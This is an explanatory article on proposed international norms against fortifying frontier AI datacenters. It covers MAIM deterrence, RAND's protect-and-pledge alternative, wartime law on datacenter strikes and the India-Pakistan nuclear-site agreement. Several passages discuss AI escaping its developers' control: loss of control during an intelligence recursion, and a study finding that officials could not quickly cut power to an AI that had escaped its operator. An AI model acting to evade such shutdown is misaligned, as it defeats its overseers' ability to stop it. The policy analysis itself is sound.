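# Norms Against Hardening AI Datacenters and How They Could Be Verified

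## What a norm against hardening AI datacenters is

A norm against hardening AI datacenters would be a shared expectation among states, written or unwritten, that none of them will fortify the large computing sites where developers build the most capable artificial intelligence. Strategists who favor such a norm argue that a state will hesitate to start a project its rival would find intolerable if it knows the rival could disable the site. Critics reply that leaving sites defenseless would tempt rivals to attack them. Much of the debate's vocabulary comes from the Cold War, especially from the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain largely undefended against each other's missiles.

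### The frontier datacenter

A datacenter is a building or cluster of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the largest sites, counts a cluster as one AI datacenter if the buildings share an owner or operator, run hardware specialized for AI and stand within roughly 10 kilometers of each other. A frontier datacenter is large enough to train or run the most capable AI systems of its day, a threshold that rises quickly. Computing capacity is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip. Leading sites in mid-2024 held the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, now holds the equivalent of about 1,475,000.

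Engineers measure the size of AI datacenters by electrical power. Colossus 2 is the largest, with an estimated 1,246 megawatts (MW) for its computing hardware alone, followed by Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 50 percent. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. These datacenter figures are outsiders' estimates. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI expects about four in five of them to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the top two could well be in the opposite order. Larger sites are planned, such as Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, which should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

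The Abilene datacenter occupies 875 acres (3.5 square kilometers) and needs a few thousand construction workers for around two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Mitchell (2025) reported in *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* that the New Carlisle campus covers 1,200 acres, with 30 planned buildings of more than 200,000 square feet each. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* estimates that the capital cost of that campus has reached $39.3 billion. Such sites typically cost $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which about $30 billion goes to computing hardware.

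Construction is quick for infrastructure on this scale. In late 2025 Epoch AI put the time from the start of work to a gigawatt (1,000 MW) of total power at one to 3.6 years, counting some unfinished sites. At New Carlisle, crews began clearing land in February 2024, and the campus passed a gigawatt of computing power in October 2026. Colossus 2, helped by an existing building, went from land clearing to 946 MW in under 16 months, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

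Such a place can be detected by the equipment that removes its heat. A standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 processors and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary datacenter. Air alone usually cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water, which flows to chillers or cooling towers. These have to stand outdoors, where they can release hot air or vapor, and they appear on satellite images as long rows of equipment beside each hall. Epoch AI measures that equipment and infers a site's power from it. New Carlisle is an exception because Amazon cools it directly with outside air, so it lacks this equipment, but Epoch's analysts still followed its growth through cleared land, finished roofs and the arrival of backup generators.

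The same features make a site hard to shield. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Connor Martin attributes datacenters' vulnerability to their size, fixed locations and interdependent systems. Drone strikes in the Gulf and in Russia exposed this vulnerability in 2026. A roof thick enough to stop a missile would have to cover many enormous halls, and the cooling equipment would still need open air.

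### What counts as hardening

Hardening means any measure that makes a datacenter harder to disable. It has five physical forms, and a state could combine them:

- Burial puts the computing halls under rock or reinforced concrete.
- Dispersal splits the work among many smaller sites, so that the loss of one costs little.
- Concealment hides a site or disguises its purpose.
- Active defense adds weapons that stop an incoming attack, such as anti-aircraft missiles or drone interceptors.
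- Redundancy means spare capacity, from extra generators and duplicate cooling to a second site that can take over.

Some of these measures look warlike, such as burying a gigawatt of computers, which no company would do to save money. Others are routine, such as backup generators. The plans for one site in Project Rainier, the Amazon program that includes New Carlisle, call for 238 diesel ones. Dispersal also has a business case, because a company that spreads a training run over several sites can use spare electricity wherever it is available. But more links between sites mean more points of failure, and in late 2025 Epoch AI guessed that training at single sites would remain usual for another two years. A norm that covered everything within the definition would forbid ordinary good engineering, so any workable version needs a threshold. The measures also differ in how quickly a state can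 add them. It has to plan burial before construction starts, but it can move an air-defense battery to a finished site.

Hardening is separate from security against theft and hacking, which mainly protects the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Staff vetting, encryption and isolated networks protect them but do nothing against a missile. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known case for leaving datacenters exposed. They ask states to forgo fortification but also to guard weights closely so that terrorists cannot steal them. The two kinds of protection partly overlap, because the paper also lists hacking and disloyal insiders among the main ways to stop a rival's project, and a site that keeps thieves off its network will also keep out many saboteurs.

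### Deterrence and vulnerability

Deterrence means discouraging an act by influencing what the other side expects to result from it. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. In the early 1970s, the United States built an antimissile system, Safeguard, near its missile silos in North Dakota so that a Soviet first strike on the silos would achieve too little to be worth launching. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would outweigh the act's gains even if the act succeeds. In the 1950s, for example, the United States warned that it might answer communist aggression with massive nuclear retaliation.

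Mutual vulnerability is a condition in which each side can do unacceptable damage to the other and neither can prevent it. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached it by about the end of the 1960s, when each could destroy the other's cities no matter who fired first. On the usual account, the standoff was stable because each side had a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines are the standard example, because an attacker who cannot find them cannot stop them from retaliating.

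These ideas are hard to apply to datacenters. Many nuclear strategists wanted cities exposed and weapons protected, because exposed cities made war unattractive and protected weapons removed the reward for striking first. Much of the disagreement about hardening is over whether a frontier datacenter is more like a city or a missile silo. The nuclear analogy does not settle this, since the same datacenter may serve ordinary customers and train a system with decisive military uses on the same day.

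Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is Hendrycks and colleagues' term for a form of deterrence in which states hold back from a bid for AI dominance because rivals would disable the project, by means ranging from covert hacking to strikes on the datacenter. It is mainly deterrence by denial, since rivals threaten to make the project itself fail. Hendrycks and colleagues also allow for threats against a state's other assets, which would be deterrence by punishment.

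### From silent restraint to treaty

States could arrive at a norm in several ways, which differ mainly in how much each side puts on record.

The loosest form of the norm is silent mutual restraint, in which each side notices that the other is not fortifying its datacenters and refrains too. The superpowers treated reconnaissance satellites this way in the 1960s. Each photographed the other from orbit, and neither fired on the other's satellites, years before any treaty covered the subject. Outsiders can easily mistake this kind of restraint for indifference, because companies already have commercial reasons to build above ground, where work is faster and cheaper. Today's exposed datacenters become evidence of a norm only once a government has a reason to fortify them and chooses not to.

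With parallel public statements, each government announces its own intentions in its own words and neither signs a common text. For example, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House and China's State Council each announced a new dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews quoted both announcements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text refers to a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, after President Trump's preferred term, with the next exchange due "by" November, while the Chinese text refers to an "AI" dialogue with the next exchange "in" November. These differences matter little, but in a pair of statements about fortification, a similar difference over which buildings count could matter a great deal.

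A written political understanding is a shared text that governments endorse without making it law. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms* describes a United Nations example, the 11 voluntary norms for cyberspace that a group of government experts agreed on in 2015 and all member states later reaffirmed. Governments are careful about signing such texts, even though they are not binding. Only 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI signed its closing declaration, and the United States and China did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

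A treaty binds its parties under international law. It can define terms, list exceptions, provide for inspection and set conditions for withdrawal. Treaties take a long time to negotiate, and in the United States they normally require a two-thirds vote of the Senate. Hendrycks and colleagues call for "formal understandings" against fortification, which could mean either a treaty or a political text.

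### Where governments and strategists stand

As of early December 2026, no government was publicly known to have proposed, adopted or rejected a norm against hardening AI datacenters. Private talks between governments would leave no public record, so the lack of one is weak evidence about what officials think.

The official talks closest to such a norm are those between Washington and Beijing on AI. In November 2024 the two governments reached an agreement on AI in nuclear command and control, which a Sandia National Laboratories paper, *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), treats as a base for wider talks on military AI. In September 2026 they announced more frequent contact, if not more substantive commitments. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described the dialogue as an exchange of views on risks and benefits, and ABC News' *China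 and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides would also speed up work on military crisis communications. Before the November round in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) listed the planned topics as sharing testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious AI incidents. These accounts do not mention the physical protection of datacenters. An alert channel could still help support a norm, if only by giving each government a way to ask about the other's excavation work.

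States' existing commitments lean, if anything, toward protection. Under one UN cyber norm, governments should not damage critical infrastructure (Digital Watch, *UN Cyber Norm F*), and under another they should protect their own, though only against threats that arrive through computer networks (Digital Watch, *UN Cyber Norm G*). The law of war also covers physical attack. *Clouds of war*, from the UN disarmament research institute UNIDIR, points to states' duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians and civilian objects under their control. A government that promised to leave a largely civilian datacenter unshielded would have to explain how the promise fits that duty.

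Strategists outside government fall into three camps. Hendrycks and colleagues would leave frontier datacenters exposed so that each power can stop a rival's project it fears, which would deter all of them from starting such projects. Others would protect the sites and have states pledge not to attack them, because they think exposed sites invite attack. A third camp would use a treaty to limit the computing power anyone may devote to AI, so that no state has to rely on threats against a rival's datacenters.

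## The case for leaving AI datacenters exposed

A March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang responds to a plan for the United States to build superintelligence first, in a crash program like the Manhattan Project, and then dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a data company. They expect rivals to sabotage any such program before it succeeds. A government that expects this too has little reason to start one, unless it thinks it can protect the datacenter.

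### Why rivals would act

Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms people at almost any intellectual work, including weapons research. In Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja's *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a podcast interview, Hendrycks sketched how quickly a state might build it. In his scenario, a company with about 200 researchers builds an AI that can do their jobs, then runs 100,000 copies of it at 100 times human speed. He and his co-authors use the term "intelligence recursion" for AI research that AI systems do entirely on their own, rather than helping people do it.

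Other states would have two reasons to fear a superintelligence project. The developer might lose control of the system, which would endanger its allies as much as its enemies, or it might keep control and use the system against its rivals. Hendrycks gave the examples of AI that makes the oceans transparent, so that a navy could find every missile submarine, and of a missile shield that works. Either would weaken a nuclear power's secure second strike. Promises of good behavior would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja doubt that an American pledge to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia.

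It is less clear how large a lead would have to be to allow domination. The policy researchers Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected that the United States and China are probably only months apart, which seems too small a gap. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could widen a gap of months into one that the loser never closes. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that a state with such a lead would still have to turn its AI into wealth or military power at an acceptable cost, and would sometimes fail. But the report is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches human performance, and its argument is weaker for a system far more capable than that. Deterrence also depends on what a rival's leaders fear, and they may be unwilling to wait to find out whether the lead is decisive.

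Hendrycks and Khoja think states that fear a rival's AI development could do a great deal about it, because frontier datacenters are hard to bury, most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for advanced chips is fragile. They also think governments would need little persuading, since intelligence agencies and cyber commands already spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology. Their closest precedent is the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear program.

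There is some evidence that strategists have begun to think this way. CNAS recommended in August 2026 that Washington run an exercise on when and how it might stop China from developing AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the recommendation's author, a national security official under President Obama, wants the government to consider military strikes on Chinese datacenters. This is a think tank's advice, though, and it covers only American threats against China. The deterrent can restrain Washington only if Beijing is also ready to act, and that part of the argument is still a forecast. Hendrycks said in 2025 that he was describing where the world might end up, not claiming that China already thought in these terms. CNAS found that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not yet the guiding goal that it is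 in Silicon Valley.

### Why a state would hold back

A government has little reason to fund a superintelligence project that it expects rivals to disable, but fortifying the datacenters could change its decision. Suppose, for illustration, that an attempt costs 1 unit and success is worth 10. The attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10 percent. If rivals can stop 19 projects in 20, the chance is at most 5 percent, and a government weighing costs and benefits would not try. Now suppose fortification raises the chance to 20 percent and the cost to 1.5 units. The expected return is then 2 units, so the attempt is worthwhile. Even fairly poor protection could therefore undo the deterrent, since the fortified project would still fail four times out of five.

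The same calculation shows a weakness in the argument. If success is worth 100 units, a 1 percent chance is enough to break even, so rivals would have to be almost certain of stopping the project to deter it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe success as bringing something close to permanent power over other states, so their deterrent needs very reliable sabotage.

Hendrycks expects that if the powers gave up the bid, they would still compete in robotics, chip manufacturing and drones, where falling behind is damaging but not fatal.

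Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish MAIM from nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a state acts before the dangerous system exists, so it does not need a secure second strike. It may not even have to reveal itself, because it can stop a project without the owner learning why it failed. This distinction suggests that a datacenter is more like a city than a missile silo. An exposed silo is a tempting target because destroying it also destroys the owner's means of retaliating. Destroying a datacenter usually leaves the victim's hackers and missiles intact, and the victim can use them against the attacker's own datacenters. The comparison with a city weakens as armed forces run more of their operations from the same datacenters.

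Hendrycks and colleagues describe the threat as an escalation ladder that starts with espionage and rises through covert sabotage, overt cyberattacks and physical strikes on datacenters to wider hostilities. They want states to discuss these rungs openly beforehand, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. They deny advocating attacks, and Hendrycks called physical strikes "pretty needless" in the Frazier interview because he expects the lower rungs to be enough.

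### What fortification would change

Fortifying a site removes steps from this escalation ladder. Burial mainly rules out physical strikes, while strong network security and strict vetting rule out much of what comes before them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes a race but doubts parts of the deterrence argument. It warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of ballistic attack would be left, and the situation would be "dangerously unstable."

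Hardening datacenters would take away states' options for acting against a rival's AI program, but not the fear that drives them to act. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' work or stealing their best models. On this view, leaving datacenters exposed gives a frightened government an option short of war.

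Hendrycks and colleagues therefore call for "formal understandings not to pursue such fortifications." Under that wording, a state would breach the understanding as soon as it began building. They add that rumors of hardening can be enough to cause alarm. Burying a large datacenter would take years, and a rival could still wreck it for most of that time but may be unable to once the site is finished. A government that hears of suspicious digging thus has a reason to act before it knows what the tunnel is for, so a false report could provoke the same reaction as a true one. An understanding would need both a rule against hardening and a way for states to dispel rumors.

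The norm would also have to cover more than burial to achieve what its proponents want, because a state that split its project among dozens of hidden sites would be as hard to stop as one that buried it at a single deep site. Hendrycks and Khoja put the rule more loosely in September 2025, writing that states should avoid hardening that others could see as a drastic escalation. This allows backup generators and fences, but whether a state has broken the rule then depends on how a rival interprets the work. The later text of *Superintelligence Strategy* does not change its wording on fortification.

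### Measures to make exposure safer

Exposure alone would leave a lot to guesswork and put bystanders at risk, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to go with it.

One proposal is to build large datacenters far from cities. Hendrycks compares this to "city avoidance" in nuclear planning, where each side aims at the other's military bases and spares its population. He wants a conflict over AI to damage machines rather than people. Current practice is mixed. Colossus 2, for example, is in Memphis, where an attack could hurt many people who have nothing to do with AI. Moving such sites to remote areas would reduce that harm, but it would also remove one reason a government might hesitate to attack. Hendrycks and colleagues would presumably accept this, since the threat of an attack does not deter if no government would dare to carry it out.

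Transparency is meant to keep states from attacking the wrong datacenters, since one answering customers' questions looks much the same from outside as one running an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand a look inside. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, as a case in which rivals gave up some secrecy for stability.

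Inspection would go further, and the paper suggests having AI systems do it. An inspecting program would read a datacenter's code and commands on site and report only whether the work complied, perhaps as a single yes or no. A human inspector might remember trade secrets, but a program that is erased after sending one bit could not carry them away. Hendrycks and colleagues call this idea speculative. Each government would have to trust a program that the other had strong reason to study for weaknesses.

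They also raise the possibility of a joint off-switch, a shared means of halting AI projects without damaging them. Replacing a violent act with a procedural one would be a great advantage, but no country seems to have done the necessary work even for itself. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026), Colgan, Bradley and colleagues found that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. One obstacle is backup power, which kept datacenters running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. A joint off-switch would therefore probably need new laws, and equipment inside the datacenters.

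This approach is meant to be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence will hold off superintelligence for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. Hendrycks and colleagues leave open that humanity might one day choose to attempt a recursion, after long preparation, under close oversight and without the pressure of a race.

### The reply to critics

By September 2025 the paper had attracted much criticism, and Hendrycks and Khoja responded to several critics by name in an essay. Khoja later said the essay perhaps makes the case for AI deterrence better than the original paper.

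The hardest objection came from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, and from David Abecassis. They argue that a racing state would lose its AI program whether it was sabotaged or backed down, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja do not really dispute the logic, but argue that the threat of sabotage would still be useful if a rival raced regardless of the consequences. The rival would have to spend heavily on hardening even if no attack ever came, and would have less left for research. If it kept hardening after other states had demanded transparency, offered talks and taken limited steps against it, those states would have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions."

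The first half of that reply depends on how much hardening costs compared with the rest of the project, and the rival may have an enormous budget. The second half assumes that hardening has no innocent explanation, which was reasonable in 2025. Since the drone strikes on datacenters in the Gulf and in Russia in 2026, however, an owner that installs air defenses can truthfully say it fears someone other than the rival superpower. A norm could restore some of the signal's value, because protection beyond what the powers had agreed was acceptable would be harder to explain away. Even then, the signal would only alert other states to the danger. Hendrycks and Khoja say those states could then consider "sober next steps," but by that time the target would be harder to disable.

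Other critics worried about mistakes. Rehman and colleagues warned that a state might attack too early on poor intelligence. Jason Ross Arnold pointed out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that states see little of each other's AI work and that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that both problems make conflict more likely but blame the race itself. They argue that rivals would be frightened and badly informed even if no one had written about deterrence, and that hiding or burying the work would leave them worse informed. This is a persuasive account of the fear, but it does less to show that exposure is the right response, because a government acting on bad intelligence can do more damage to an unprotected datacenter.

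Timing is also disputed. Abecassis argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. If so, even a completely exposed site could finish its work before a rival had decided what to do. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months to years, and suggest that if Abecassis is right, states could draw their red lines earlier and use the transparency measures to detect preparations.

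### Open to rivals, closed to terrorists

Hendrycks and colleagues want model weights guarded because terrorists might use a stolen model to design a biological weapon, and threats are unlikely to stop people who do not expect to survive. They consider security against superpowers much less urgent than keeping out terrorists and disloyal insiders.

Hendrycks went further in the Frazier interview. He said that making an American AI company secure against a superpower's spies would take many years, and that the company would lose much of its workforce, since many leading researchers are Chinese nationals and others might not want to work under security clearance. He also thought success would make the world less stable, because rivals would no longer know what was going on inside the company.

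Hendrycks's position therefore requires security that can stop a terrorist group but not a foreign intelligence service, and the two are hard to separate in practice. Companies have strong commercial reasons to keep Chinese or American competitors from copying their models, and few governments would tell them to limit that protection. The distinction is easier to make with physical security, since guards and locked doors can stop a small armed group but not a missile. But a norm that covered only concrete and air defenses would let companies block espionage and sabotage, the less escalatory steps that he relies on to make physical strikes unnecessary.

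## The case for protecting datacenters and promising not to attack them

Researchers at RAND have developed the main alternative to leaving datacenters exposed, which is for states to make AI projects hard to attack. One of the researchers also wants the United States and China to promise not to attack them. Their argument began with a March 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, in which Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr responded to the MAIM proposal.

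### Why threats of sabotage might not work

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an early 2026 essay by Mazarr, restates the commentary's objections. One is that the threat is not credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. This objection is strongest against a plan to cripple a whole industry from the air. Hendrycks and colleagues instead propose disabling a single dangerous project, preferably by hacking. Even then, a developer that lost one site might move its work to another, and the attacker would have to strike again.

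A state would also struggle to decide when to attack, because AI improves through many small steps and none obviously marks the point at which a rival's project becomes intolerable. Mazarr doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. If both governments were ready to strike, each would watch the other anxiously and could easily misread what it saw. The RAND commentary called this a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror." The threat of attack might also encourage the leading state to hurry, since it could block an attack if it reached superintelligence before anyone struck.

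Rivals may have less to fear than MAIM assumes. In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would not overturn nuclear deterrence. He thinks it would neither let a state destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in one strike nor give it a perfect missile defense. The state could not test either one realistically, and its rival could respond with decoys or new ways of delivering its weapons. If he is right, the loser of the race would still be safe from invasion, and bombing a nuclear-armed rival's datacenters would not be worth the risk. But Fearon is writing about AGI, and Hendrycks is worried about more capable AI than that.

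### Denial, punishment and reassurance

Mueller's chapter in the same collection is about how the United States or China could keep the other from attacking its AI program. He warns against assuming that Beijing wants to attack, since it might prefer to let American companies reach AGI first, learn what it can through espionage and then put the technology to better use. He describes three approaches to a rival that does want to attack, corresponding to denial, punishment and reassurance.

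Denial would consist of active defenses, concealment, hardened targets and spare capacity. Its advantage is that the adversary does not have to believe any threat or promise. But the owner bears most of the burden in advance, including slower research, and an attacker can look for whatever weak point remains. Denial also depends on attacks requiring substantial resources, and some kinds of sabotage require so little that a state might attempt them even with a tiny chance of success. Mueller also counts preemption as denial, meaning strikes on the adversary's means of attack before it can use them, and acknowledges that this could start a major war.

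Punishment would probably have to reach beyond the attacker's own AI industry. A country that is losing the race might sacrifice its weaker program to destroy the leader's, which Mueller compares to trading a rook for a queen. Nuclear and conventional forces probably deter a large bombardment, but they are less of a deterrent to a small act of sabotage, especially if the victim cannot tell who did it. Placing likely targets near civilians would make retaliation more believable, because an attack would be more likely to escalate, but Hendrycks wants datacenters far from cities.

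Reassurance makes peace more attractive to the rival. Mueller's examples include joint AI development, transparency and datacenters deliberately left exposed to attack, for which he cites Hendrycks and colleagues. He sees several problems with exposure. It reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to deter misbehavior, and the American AI sector is so large and has so much duplication that making it vulnerable enough would take a major effort. Private companies own most of it and would have to agree. A suspicious government also tends to notice whatever fits its suspicions, so it might give little credit for the restraint.

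Mueller therefore advises each state to minimize visible weaknesses that might invite an attack. He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI could do militarily, and both sides to keep talking. He argues that most protective measures should not alarm a rival, because they add little offensive power. This is a central disagreement with the MAIM proposal. If a rival already fears an AI project, putting a concrete roof over it makes the project more frightening, even though the roof has no offensive use.

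### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

Under Mazarr's proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, and Washington could adopt this commitment as official doctrine. Mazarr admits that the two governments trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he treats the pledge as a base for further measures. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible on foreign AI programs and keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind.

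The most important part of Mazarr's plan is resilience, both of society and of the AI industry. To ensure that no preemptive strike on American AI could succeed, he proposes hiding, dispersing, hardening and defending the infrastructure, and adding redundancy. These are the five forms of hardening that a non-hardening norm would restrict, so a government could not adopt his full plan and also join such a norm.

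Mazarr claims that MAIM inverts the logic of nuclear deterrence. On his account, the Cold War was stable because each superpower had a secure second strike, whereas MAIM relies on each side being able to carry out a successful first strike. He wants to restore the older condition, in which an attacker cannot expect to escape retaliation.

His limited history is sound, but a state that lost a datacenter could usually still retaliate. The need to guarantee retaliation is therefore a reason to protect missiles and hackers, while the case for hardening datacenters must rest on denial.

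Resilient Equilibrium also recommends trying to learn everything about a rival's AI while concealing parts of one's own. These goals conflict if both powers pursue them, because the better they hid their work, the harder it would be for either to confirm that it was not falling behind. Mazarr is counting on that confidence to keep them calm. He worries less about this conflict because he expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, with many of its benefits taking years to become usable power, so that no single hidden advance would let one state dominate the rest. He concedes that a sudden threshold could change that.

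In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as these evolve. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating. The strategy aims to avoid disaster during the AI race and keep future options open, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It could appeal to a government that distrusts Chinese promises, because resilience does not depend on them. However, Chinese officials could mistake new American countermeasures for preparations to attack.

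### What the law already forbids

A no-attack pledge would add to laws that already protect many datacenters. In peacetime, the United Nations Charter bans the use of force except in self-defense or with the Security Council's approval. Mueller notes that preemptive war, fought to stop an imminent attack, may be legal, but preventive war usually is not. A missile strike on a datacenter to stop a future superintelligence would normally be preventive.

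Rehman and his co-authors called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, reply that the bid for total dominance is the coercive act, that other states could consider it an act of war, and that threatening to disable the project is self-defense. Their argument would stretch the law a long way, because the UN Charter recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," and training a model is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense.

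Once a war has begun, the law of armed conflict applies, and attacks on datacenters in the Gulf have given lawyers a real case to debate. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and a third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon after. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces then bombed at least two datacenters in Tehran.

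Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains the legal test. Every object is either civilian, and so protected from direct attack, or a military objective. A datacenter becomes a military objective if its present or intended use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A datacenter running targeting software would qualify. A site would not qualify merely because its owner has a contract with an army, or because it once trained a model that the army now runs elsewhere. The prevailing view is that an attacker must treat the site as civilian if doubt remains.

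This test fits frontier datacenters badly. A site training a general-purpose model may be making something an army will want next year, but the law does not count speculative advantages. The facts are also hard to establish. Buzatu (2026) points out in *Bombing Clouds* that cloud providers move work between sites and keep their systems opaque for security, so an outsider can seldom tell what a particular building is being used for.

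Many datacenters serve both the military and the public. Under the prevailing interpretation, military use makes the whole building a military objective, but lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to the civilian part. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not weigh damage to civilian servers inside such a building, at least if it cannot hit the military ones separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must count that damage and call off the strike if it would be excessive compared with the military gain. Under both views, the attacker must also consider harm to people nearby and foreseeable injuries or deaths from lost services, such as hospital systems. Losing access to a bank account does not count unless it leads to physical harm.

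In the ICRC's view, redundancy could strengthen a site's legal protection. According to Just Security, if an army keeps copies of its data at several centers, destroying one brings little advantage and so justifies less civilian damage. But spreading military work across more civilian sites for this reason would expose more of them to attack.

Some lawyers and campaigners want stricter limits. Moffet and Travers consider attacks on datacenters generally prohibited, because a bomb cannot hit military servers while sparing civilian ones. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, says datacenters should not be lawful targets at all. States are unlikely to agree widely on this, given their past conduct. A dataset compiled by Hathaway, Khan and Revkin shows that American airstrikes in Iraq and Syria from 2014 to 2018 hit a wide range of objects with both civilian and military uses.

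### Proposals to protect datacenters

Most proposals that followed the Gulf strikes call for separating military from civilian computing. South Korea already keeps military data in a dedicated center, so when North Korea attacked it in 2017, civilian services were unaffected. Buzatu wants other states to separate the two as far as feasible, and suggests that governments, companies and civil society work out how the law applies. Her model is the Montreux Document of 2008, a nonbinding text on private military companies. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick et al., 2026) also advises separation but warns that many companies may not be able to do this yet, since armies often buy the same products as civilian customers.

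The ICRC is developing a digital emblem, a machine-readable version of the red cross that would mark the computer systems of hospitals and some humanitarian organizations. Engineers began work on a technical standard in 2025, and the ICRC had a prototype by July 2026. The emblem would signal existing protections. Hickey and colleagues doubt that it would solve the problem of shared datacenters. They suggest that companies instead publicize a shared site's civilian role and the harm an attack would do, because an attacker must take such information into account.

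*When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) urges governments to spread datacenters out geographically and treat them as critical infrastructure. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports growing calls for that status. UNIDIR suggests using the UN's Global Mechanism, a new forum on the security of information technology, to discuss voluntary norms for shared infrastructure.

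These ideas mainly address wars already under way between states, or harm to bystanders. Separation would do little to protect a frontier datacenter that a rival wants to destroy because of the model inside, whoever its customers are. Mazarr's pledge is meant for that case.

### The India-Pakistan agreement

India and Pakistan have made a similar promise about nuclear sites. In the 1980s Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant at Kahuta, as Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. Prime ministers Rajiv Gandhi and Benazir Bhutto signed an agreement on December 31, 1988, and it took effect in January 1991. Each country promises not to damage the other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. The agreement covers reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, and other sites that hold nuclear fuel or large amounts of radioactive material. Every January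 1 the two governments exchange lists giving the latitude and longitude of each site, but neither inspects the other's sites.

India and Pakistan have exchanged the lists every year since 1992, through the Kargil war of 1999, a long military standoff in 2001 and 2002, and airstrikes in 2019. The January 2026 exchange came less than eight months after four days of fighting in which each side hit the other's air bases. During those four days, rumors spread that India had struck Kirana Hills, an area that analysts associate with Pakistan's nuclear weapons. A senior Indian air force officer denied it. Because the lists are confidential, outsiders cannot tell whether the agreement covers Kirana Hills. No attack on a listed site is publicly known.

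The record of India and Pakistan shows that bitter rivals can keep a narrow promise for decades without inspections. It is weaker evidence that the promise itself prevented attacks. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and radiation from a wrecked reactor could drift back over the attacker's own territory, which is not a risk with datacenters. By 1991 Pakistan could probably build a bomb, so an Indian strike could do little to prevent one. A pledge on datacenters would have to hold while a preventive attack still seemed worthwhile.

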